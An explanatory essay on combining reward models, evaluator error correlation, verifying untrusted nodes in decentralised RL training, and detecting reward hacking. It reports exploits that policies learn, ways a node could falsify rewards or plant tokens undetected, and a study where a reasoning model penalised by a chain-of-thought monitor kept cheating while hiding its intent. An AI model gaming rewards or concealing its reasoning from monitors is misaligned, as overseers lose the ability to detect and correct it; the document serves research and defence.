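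A server that filters updates by distance can also remove an honest client and keep an attacker. Al Mamun and colleagues' attack needed only small changes to the weights, so its updates could look ordinary, while an honest client with unusual tastes may need a much larger change.

A trained probe has the same problem, because someone has to label its examples. People can generally agree that instructions for causing harm are malicious, but there is no such agreement on how to label a preference for plain replies. If all the examples labelled honest come from the majority, the probe may learn to flag the minority's updates as suspicious.

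The server could also keep each group's selector and use it to train a separate policy for that group, so the screen-reader users would get a model that writes plain replies. An attack would then mainly affect the group that the attacker joined. But the server would have to train and store several models, and a small group would be easier for an attacker to take over.

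## What combining several evaluators can and cannot prevent

A completion that fools one evaluator may not fool another, so organisers can have several evaluators score each completion and train the policy on a combination of the scores. The rules for combining scores mostly act on the outputs of finished evaluators, unlike the robust rules for client updates, which act on an evaluator's weights during training. Combining scores makes exploits harder to find if the evaluators have different weaknesses, but not if they all have the same weakness.

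### Ways to combine scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score that any evaluator gives. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

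Here $R_i$ is the score from evaluator $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, and the sum divided by $k$ is their variance. In best-of-N sampling, Coste and colleagues had the best results with $\lambda = 0.5$.

Suppose three evaluators score three completions of one prompt:

| Completion | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
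| Exploit that fools only the first evaluator | 14, 5, 5 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks both exploits above the correct answer. The cautious rules move the exploit that fools one evaluator to the bottom, but all three rules rank the exploit that fools every evaluator first. The cautious rules also widen that exploit's lead over the correct answer, from 2 points under the mean to 3 and 2.3, because the evaluators disagree slightly about the correct answer and not at all about the exploit.

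Worst-case scoring also needs the evaluators to use the same scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. If the first evaluator subtracted 10 from its three scores, the mean would still rank the completions in the same order. But the worst-case scores would become −4, 4 and −1, and the exploit that fools only that evaluator would rank first. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a term to the reward models' training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

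When participants supply the evaluators, a worst-case rule also gives each participant a veto. One node could decide which completions succeed by scoring every good answer at −100. The median would resist a single extreme score in either direction.

Penalising disagreement between evaluators can also penalise completions that people sincerely disagree about. Suppose eight of ten evaluators give a reply with a table 8 points and a plain reply 4, while the other two, trained on screen-reader users' preferences, give the table 3 and the plain reply 9. The table has a mean of 7 and the plain reply a mean of 5, and both have a variance of 4. Subtracting $\lambda = 0.5$ times the variance leaves them with 5 and 3 points, so a mediocre reply that every evaluator scores at 6 beats both.

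### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules by extending Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which a "gold" reward model stands in for people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with best-of-N sampling (up to 12,500 completions per prompt) and with PPO (3,000 steps).

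In best-of-N sampling, the combined scores improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model (the abstract gives 70% as the largest gain). With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimised, but the two cautious rules did not. In PPO, the cautious rules needed a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting model to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

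This set-up favoured ensembles because the flipped labels were random. Human labels can also contain systematic mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same mistake.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and obtained a less encouraging result. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text each model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

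The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 completions, they picked different ones more than half the time on both the summarising and helpfulness tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices.

The team compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds and ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. On the summarising task, the largest models had these win rates against the starting policy in best-of-N sampling:

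| Evaluator | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

These comparisons used a larger reward model as the judge. It was trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. In policies trained with reinforcement learning, a separate judge not trained on those preferences found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

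Some exploits persisted even when the combined reward models had different pretraining. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer claims mean fewer possible errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that policies move towards completions unlike any in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

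### Averaging the weights of reward models

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single model, as Wu and colleagues' server does with its clients' selectors. Ramé and colleagues fine-tune the reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and other settings.

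When the fine-tuned models' weights are close together, the combined model's score is close to the mean of the individual scores. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to explain the remaining difference. If a share $p$ of fine-tuning runs learn to use some feature of the text, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the models' weights, as WARM does, gives it one proportional to $p^2$. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore gets a weight of 0.2 in the mean score but 0.04 in WARM. A feature that every run learns gets a weight of 1 in both.

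Averaging the weights of several reward models, as WARM does, should help with noisy labels, since different runs memorise different ones. When the WARM researchers swapped 25% of the labels, the combined model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging two models' scores did, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. In theory, though, averaging the weights does not reduce a flaw that all the runs learn. This fits Hahm and colleagues' experiment, in which an unwanted keyword came to appear in 100% of completions even with WARM.

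In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The WARM policy's score from a separate, larger reward model still fell eventually. Combining ten models instead of six delayed the fall but did not raise the peak. The researchers compared WARM only with an ensemble of two separate models, because larger ensembles needed too much computation, so the experiments do not show how it compares with an ensemble of five or ten.

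WARM also cannot combine models with different pretraining, the kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. Averaging weights works only if the models started from the same pretrained model, because otherwise weights at the same position in two networks can have unrelated functions. Nodes that use evaluators from different model families have to combine scores instead.

### How many independent evaluators a panel is worth

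Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much of the error a mean removes. They treat each evaluator's score as the completion's true quality, plus a constant for that evaluator and prompt, plus an error that varies between completions. Suppose each of $J$ evaluators has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is $\rho$. The variance of a mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by $J^2$. With $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, this gives

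$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. A panel of independent evaluators with the same variance would need only

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

members. This is the effective number of evaluators, and it can be very small:

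| Correlation between errors | 5 evaluators | 50 evaluators | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 8.47 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.18 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five evaluators reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 18%, and averaging 50 reduces it by 22%.

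### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

It would be convenient to estimate this risk from how much the evaluators disagree. But disagreement measures only the errors that averaging can remove. Suppose each error is the sum of a part $c$ that all evaluators share, the common-mode error, and an independent part $u$ that belongs to one evaluator. Then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

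If each evaluator in a panel of five has a total error variance of 1, and a shared error accounts for 0.9 of it, the expected disagreement is only 0.08, but the mean's error variance is 0.92. In a second panel where the shared error accounts for only 0.1, the expected disagreement is nine times as large, at 0.72, but the mean is much more reliable, with an error variance of 0.28.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem. Suppose three evaluators all give a completion 9 points. It may deserve 9, or it may deserve 2 and contain something that raises all three scores by 7. More generally, adding an amount $h$ to each completion's true quality and subtracting the same $h$ from every evaluator's error on that completion changes the shared error but leaves every score, and therefore every statistic calculated from the scores, the same. The amount can differ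 between completions, as long as it averages zero over them. Organisers therefore need evidence of quality from outside the panel, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### Search finds the largest errors

Best-of-N sampling with a panel's combined scores favours completions that the panel overrates. Let $K$ be the number of candidates and $v$ the variance of the mean error, and assume that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with that variance. Apart from the constant for the prompt, Afrin and Shihab show that the selected completion's expected overstatement (its score minus its true quality) is at most

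$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The selected completion's error cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ candidates. For any positive number $s$, the expected value of that largest error is at most $(\ln K)/s + sv/2$. Choosing $s = \sqrt{2\ln K/v}$ minimises this bound and gives the formula.

With five evaluators, a correlation of 0.6 and $\sigma = 1$, $v$ is 0.68. The bound is 1.94 for 16 candidates, 2.75 for 256 and 3.36 for 4,096. Increasing the panel to 50 evaluators lowers the bound for 16 candidates only to 1.84, and sampling 23 candidates instead of 16 would cancel that improvement.

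The expected loss of quality from not choosing the best candidate is at most twice the bound. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest one grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln K}$ when $K$ is large, but this does not prove that the loss of quality grows at the same rate.

### What reinforcement learning changes

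The bound applies to candidates from a fixed source. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new candidate still average zero and have the same limit on their spread, whatever the search has found so far. Reinforcement learning can break this condition, because an exploit that earns a high score becomes more common in later completions. Afrin and Shihab say their extension does not cover such training.

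The loss of quality in the theorem is also relative to the best of the sampled candidates, so it may be close to zero even when every candidate is bad. Suppose a policy has learned an exploit that appears in all 16 completions of a prompt and adds 5 points to each score. Those 5 points become part of the constant for that prompt and don't affect which completion wins.

The correlation between evaluators can also change during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a policy made their reward models agree less about how to rank its completions. In the same kind of training, policies produced more of the lists and overlong summaries that all the reward models rewarded. An organiser who took the falling agreement to mean that the evaluators were becoming more independent could have missed these shared exploits.

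### Outside anchors and tests on real models

Measuring the shared error requires an outside estimate of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A common choice is a stronger judge from outside the panel. But if that judge makes a mistake, subtracting its score from each evaluator's adds the same amount to every evaluator's apparent error. The mistake cannot be distinguished from one that the whole panel shares, so a noisy anchor makes the panel seem worse than it is.

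Two anchors can solve this problem. Let $\bar{e}$ be the panel's mean error, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the anchors' errors. Subtracting each anchor from the panel's score leaves $\bar{e} - \eta_1$ and $\bar{e} - \eta_2$, and their product is

$$\bar{e}^2 - \bar{e}\eta_1 - \bar{e}\eta_2 + \eta_1\eta_2$$

If all three errors average zero and are independent of one another, the last three terms average zero, leaving the variance of $\bar{e}$. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, and two anchors gave 0.623.

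Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. They compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors, and the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the choice of anchor would therefore largely determine which evaluators looked reliable.

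The pair also tested panels of real reward models. One test used five reward models from three families, two small language models to write the completions, and a separate reward model as the anchor. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators, though the true number may be somewhat higher because noise in the single anchor inflates the measured shared error. With 32 candidates, the panel reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46% for the two language models compared with one evaluator, but it reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The panel also included reward models other than the one used alone, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having more evaluators from that of having better ones.

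A second test avoided this by trying all 31 combinations of five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers. With 32 candidates per problem, the mean of all five models selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. Single reward models scored, on average, 2.8 percentage points lower than the mean of all five. The worst-case rule, the disagreement penalty and a rule that weighted evaluators by their error correlations each reached 10.8%, but the difference from the plain mean was well within the margin of error. The language model that wrote the candidates rarely solved a problem, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules.

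Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee for real tasks that does not assume normally distributed errors. With their 80 pairs of completions, the guarantee was too loose to exclude any possible error. They estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Errors across model families

Evaluators from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when their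 companies and architectures were different.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. They measured similarity as agreement beyond the level expected by chance given the models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). A policy trained against a judge from its own family could therefore earn rewards for mistakes that the judge would also make.

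*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine LLM judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority among 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%.

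If the judges had made the same number of mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time on the first dataset. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings. But a test with pairs of chatbot replies gave nearly the same effective number, 2.0.

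The pattern also appears in specialised knowledge. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These studies measured errors on fixed questions, with no policy searching for the errors. A panel can also be useful even if its best member is as accurate as the panel, since organisers often do not know in advance which member is best. In Afrin and Shihab's second test, the reward model that looked best beforehand selected a correct answer on 7.5% of problems, compared with 10.0% for the mean of all five, though this difference was also within the margin of error.

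### Newer repairs

CARE, a recent method from Jitian Zhao and colleagues, tries to correct for shared errors by modelling the common influences on a panel's scores and separating them from quality. Kohli cites a reduction of up to 25% in aggregation error. In Afrin and Shihab's test with 32 candidates, however, CARE selected a correct answer on 9.2% of problems, slightly less often than the plain mean did. CARE also needs assumptions about how the shared influences affect the scores, because the scores alone are not enough to identify those influences. Kohli tested two older methods, one that weights judges by accuracy and one that estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes. Even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

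Other methods change the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims to correct for the difference between the policy that produced the preference data and the one being trained. This could reduce shared errors caused by that difference, which Eisenstein and colleagues suspect is the source of the surviving exploits. It would not remove mistakes in the human labels.

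Fixing one known bias may also move the problem elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such fixes redirect optimisation pressure. Consistent with this, blocking one empty reply in the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* usually led the policy to another.

### Letting nodes choose their own evaluators

A decentralised run could obtain a varied panel of evaluators with few extra resources if each node chose its own. A trusted trainer could send each completion to several nodes and combine their scores. In a swarm where each node scores other nodes' completions with its own evaluator, an exploit would earn rewards only on nodes whose evaluators accept it. This is an inference from the studies above, which did not test evaluators in decentralised training.

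The benefit depends on which models the nodes choose. Suppose 20 nodes each use a different evaluator, and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's figure. The nodes then count as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.4) = 2.33 independent evaluators. If 16 of them instead use copies of one popular model, whose errors are identical, the variance of the mean error rises from 0.43 to 0.79 times that of a single evaluator, and the 20 nodes count as only 1.27 independent evaluators. Giving one vote to each of the five distinct models, rather than to each node, would raise this to 1.92.

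Nodes that choose their evaluator models independently may still choose similar ones. Most would probably pick a model that ranks high on a public leaderboard and fits on their hardware, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors. In their simulated job market, twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. In a swarm, an unusual but correct answer could similarly fail on nearly every node.

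A less accurate evaluator can therefore be a better addition than a more accurate one. In the panel of five, where the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the mean error is 0.68. Adding 45 more evaluators of the same kind lowers it to 0.61. Adding one evaluator instead, with twice the error variance of each existing member but errors independent of theirs, lowers it to 0.53. Organisers could look for such an evaluator by having every candidate score the same completions, but they would need to know the quality of those completions from another source, such as an exact answer check or careful human grading.

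## Checking contributors' work and monitoring for reward hacking

A panel of evaluators helps only if nodes run it and report the scores it gave. An operator who wants to save electricity could upload text from a cheaper model, and a saboteur could invent scores. Organisers therefore need to check both that each node did the computation it reported and that the reward still tracks what people want. These checks need different tools, and a run can pass every test for one while failing badly on the other.

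### What INTELLECT-2's validators check

The INTELLECT-2 team accepted completions from machines it did not control and checked the completions in several ways before training. The most elaborate check, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), confirms that a node used the right model.

For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it uses to calculate the probabilities for the next token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. TOPLOC records the 128 largest at every 32nd token and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes. It uses the largest numbers because rounding differences between machines rarely change them much. The node uploads this record with its completion, which commits the node to a particular computation.

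A validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. This is faster than generating the text, because a model has to generate text one token at a time but can process existing text all at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the check is up to 100 times faster, and that making the record slowed their contributors' machines by only about 1%.

The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because different processors give slightly different results even when contributors are honest. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the validator allowed up to 38 of the 128 numbers to differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28. At least 67 differed when someone had secretly added "praise tacos" as an instruction in the prompt, and at least 125 differed when someone had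 used a different model. The validator did not reject any honest runs or accept any altered ones.

Smaller changes are harder to catch, and Ong and colleagues list slight updates to a model's weights among them. Each step of reinforcement learning makes such an update, so a node that skipped a 62-gigabyte download and used the previous step's weights might go undetected. This would probably do little harm, since INTELLECT-2's small-scale test found no damage from delays of up to four steps.

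Validators can use a TOPLOC record to confirm that the right model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. A node could generate a completion with a smaller model, then run the large model over it once to produce a valid record. The validators therefore also check the probabilities that the large model assigns to the tokens. Most of these are close to 1 if the large model generated the completion, but a second cluster appears near 0 if a smaller model did.

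| Check | Dishonest act that it catches |
|---|---|
| TOPLOC record | Using a different model or changing the prompt |
| Token sampling | Writing the text with a cheaper model |
| Termination | Cutting completions short to save computation |
| Prompts fixed by a seed | Choosing easy prompts or ones already answered |
| Bounds on reported values | Reporting an impossible reward or advantage |
| File format | Uploading a file that would crash the trainer |

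A completion passes the termination check if it reaches the maximum length or ends with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. The check can also reject completions from honest nodes. If the model gives the end marker a 5% probability at some point, an honest node will stop there one time in twenty and fail the check.

A node seeds its random choice of prompts by multiplying its address by the step number and adding the number of files it has already submitted in that step, so a validator can repeat the choice. But Jaghouar and colleagues describe no similar rule for the completions. A node's operator could sample fifty completions of a prompt and upload the sixteen they prefer, and each would pass every test in the table. This takes extra computation, so it would not appeal to an operator trying to avoid work, but it might appeal to a saboteur.

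The token-sampling test also checks the overall distribution of probabilities, but five planted tokens in a 10,000-token completion (0.05%) would hardly change it. The likelihood filter that Blagoev and colleagues tested on shared completions checks every token and would be more likely to detect them.

### Rewards that nobody recomputes

INTELLECT-2's validators check that reported rewards and advantages fall within set limits, but Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe anyone recalculating the rewards. Unless the team ran a check that it did not describe, a contributor could report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer, and the validators would accept it because 1 is within the limits.

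The penalty for missing the target length also requires wide limits. At 0.0003 per token, a wrong answer of 32,000 tokens with a target of 2,000 would earn about −9, so honest rewards can range from roughly −9 to 1.

One false report can have a large effect. Suppose all sixteen completions of a prompt are wrong, but the node reports one as correct. Ignoring the length penalty, that completion gets an advantage of 3.87. If the node had reported all sixteen as wrong, the trainer would have discarded the group.

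Recomputing rewards, as grail-v0's validators do, would usually take very little computation, because most of the tasks were mathematics problems, for which a validator only has to compare the final answer with the known one. For the programming tasks, a validator has to run code from strangers, which requires an isolated environment.

### How large the penalty must be

Checking every upload would be slow, so INTELLECT-2's validators check a random selection and typically finish within a minute. If an upload fails the check, the organisers expel the node and "slash" it, which in such networks usually means taking part of the node's deposit. Nodes do not know in advance which uploads the validators will choose, so they have a reason to be honest about all of them.

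Whether the reason is strong enough depends on the numbers. Let $a$ be the chance of an audit, $g$ the gain from cheating if no audit takes place, and $L$ the penalty if one does. A cheat expects to gain $(1-a)g$ and lose $aL$, so honesty pays when

$$aL > (1-a)g \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{g} > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If the chance of an audit is 1%, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. At 10% it must be more than nine times the gain, and at 50% it need only equal the gain.

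This assumes that an audit always exposes the cheat. If it does so with probability $d$, then $ad$ replaces $a$ in the formula. If audits are carried out 10% of the time and each has an 80% chance of exposing a cheat, the penalty must be 11.5 times the gain. For false rewards in INTELLECT-2, $d$ appears to be zero while the reward stays within its limits, so no penalty would be large enough.

Audits also have to avoid rejecting honest nodes' work. If a check wrongly rejects one honest upload in a thousand, an honest node that goes through 1,000 checks has a 63% chance of at least one false rejection. A heavy penalty would then drive away contributors the run depends on.

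An open network also cannot take more from a node than the node has deposited. Expulsion adds to the penalty if the node would otherwise have earned money for months, but adds little if its owner can register again under a new name. A saboteur may also have a motive unrelated to payment. If getting the model to learn a certain behaviour is worth $10,000 to someone, a 10% chance of being audited deters them only if they stand to lose more than $90,000.

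Random audits are better at stopping attacks that need many uploads than attacks that need only a few. If 10% of uploads are audited, the chance that fifty bad uploads in a row all escape is 0.5%. However, an average of nine bad uploads will get through before one is audited, and the policy may already have trained on them.

### Settling disputes with a referee

INTELLECT-2's audits need validators that everyone trusts and that can run the full model. *Verde*, by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Gensyn, proposes a method that needs neither. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

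If two computations start from the same point and end differently, there must be a first step at which they differ, and the referee can search for it. Suppose the job is 8,000 training steps, and each provider saves 20 checkpoints and sends the referee a short fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each. The referee finds the first pair of fingerprints that differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, then rerun those 20 to find the single step in dispute. Each provider has then repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the work.

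The providers then send fingerprints of every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where their fingerprints differ and, if necessary, carries it out itself. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The method works only if honest providers get results that are identical to the last bit. Ordinary hardware does not ensure this, because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then another 0.4 gives 100, since each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library called RepOps, which fixes the order on every machine but runs somewhat slower.

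Fixing the order made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 98% longer to generate text. Running the job this way with two providers would take about four times as much computation as running it once without a check. Cryptographic proofs don't need a second provider, but they require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job being checked. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take 23 days to produce a proof for a single 2,000-token reply.

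Verde guarantees that the client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If one party secretly controls 30% of a large pool and the client picks two providers at random, there is a 9% chance that both belong to that party and agree on a false result. With three providers, the chance falls to 2.7%, but the computation rises by half. Separate providers can also fail together if they rent machines from the same data centre.

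RepOps has so far worked only on a single processor and at a higher numerical precision than most large models use. Arun and colleagues leave models spread over several processors, like INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter policy, to future work. The method is more realistic for the small models in a swarm. Exact reproducibility would also let organisers set the random numbers behind each completion, so a node could no longer generate fifty completions and choose which to upload.

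### An honest node with a hacked reward

Even if every node could prove that it had followed its instructions exactly, the policy could still learn to hack the reward. For example, an honest node downloads the current policy and samples a reply to its assigned prompt, but the reply contains no answer. The agreed LLM judge accepts it anyway, so the node reports a reward of 1. The node passes every check because its TOPLOC record is valid, its tokens are likely under the policy, and anyone who recomputes the reward also gets 1. Training on this reward then teaches the policy to write more replies without answers.

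Wang and colleagues call the difference between the true objective and the training reward the "proxy gap":

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

$\tilde{r}$ is the reward that training uses for completion $y$ of prompt $x$, and $r^{\star}$ is what the developers want. A proof of computation shows that the node calculated $\tilde{r}$ correctly. The proof does not depend on $r^{\star}$, so it is equally valid however much $\tilde{r}$ differs from $r^{\star}$.

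Penalties do not help either, because nobody has cheated. If the organisers expelled the node, its replacement would run the same policy and judge and submit the same kind of reply. To detect the problem, organisers have to examine the content of the completions and compare the reward with another measure of quality.

### Comparing the reward with a hidden check

The most direct way to detect reward hacking is to set aside some prompts and measure quality on them with a method that training never uses, such as careful grading by experts, a larger set of unit tests or an exact answer check. If the training reward keeps rising while this hidden measure stays level or falls, the policy has probably found a weakness in the evaluator. Huang and colleagues recognised the collapse of their maths policy by comparing its reward with GPT-4o's verdicts.

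The comparison should be between completions of the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Landesberg (2026) in which a judge's overall correlation with the correct labels greatly overstated how well it could pick the best of four replies. The overall figure mostly reflected the differences between prompts. A small example shows how misleading this can be:

| Completion | Judge's score | True quality |
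|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, reply A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy prompt, reply B | 8 | 9 |
| Hard prompt, reply A | 3 | 2 |
| Hard prompt, reply B | 2 | 3 |

The correlation over all four replies is 0.95, but the judge scores the worse reply higher for each prompt. GRPO uses only score differences between replies to the same prompt, so it would reinforce the worse reply both times.

A small hidden check can catch an exploit early. In the main experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the rarest pattern that a policy went on to exploit appeared and earned a reward in about 0.75% of completions. A grader who reads 400 randomly chosen completions has a 95% chance of seeing such a pattern at least once. A sample of this size would almost certainly miss an exploit that begins at one completion in 10,000 until it had spread.

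Keeping the check out of the training loop also requires organisers to use one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and another to measure its accuracy. Suppose they measure accuracy on 400 fresh prompts at each of 20 checkpoints, then release the checkpoint with the highest score. If the policy gets about half the prompts right, each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good, the highest score will be about 4.7 points too high on average.

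A hidden check finds only the faults it tests for. For example, an answer check would miss a planted phrase in a correct solution, so someone also has to read the completions.

### Changing the style but not the content

Some tests do not need careful labels, which are expensive. One is to change something about a completion that should not affect its score and check whether the score changes. Afrin and Shihab mention work by Akter and colleagues (2026) that uses controlled changes of this kind to distinguish better content from features that only raise the score.

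Suppose a policy's average reward rises from 5.0 to 6.2 during training. The organisers take replies from before and after the rise, have another model rewrite them in the same plain style and at similar length, and score them again. If the averages are now 5.0 and 5.3, only 0.3 of the 1.2-point gain remains. The rest probably came from the tone, layout or length of the new replies.

The opposite test keeps the style and damages the content, for instance by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. If an evaluator's score hardly changes, it depends little on the content of the answer. Developers can run both tests on a judge before training begins, along with the audits for empty replies. Running them during training as well lets developers use the current policy's completions, which may be unlike anything in the original audit.

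The test depends on a clear distinction between style and content, which does not always exist. A longer explanation may be padding for an expert but essential for a beginner. The rewriting model can also correct mistakes or introduce new ones, so someone should read a sample of the rewritten replies. The test may also miss invented sources in a reply, because the rewritten version will normally contain them too and both versions may get the same high score.

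### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another language model can read this text and flag signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass the tests without solving the problem, even when the final answer looks faultless. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

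Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such monitors in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it sometimes learned to pass the tests without writing a working program. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more of this than one that was given only its actions and outputs, even though the monitor was weaker than the model it checked.

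The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the model lost reward whenever its reasoning revealed a hack. A little of this training improved the results. After more of it, the model still cheated at a high rate but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning, and the monitor missed much of the cheating.

The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why. Suppose all twelve completions in a group cheat and pass the tests. The monitor flags nine, which get a reward of 0, and misses three, which get 1. Those three each have an advantage of 1.73. Since all twelve cheated, training reinforces whatever made the monitor miss these three. If some completions in the group had been honest and successful, they would have earned the same advantage as the undetected cheats, and training could have encouraged honesty too, but hard problems may produce few such completions.

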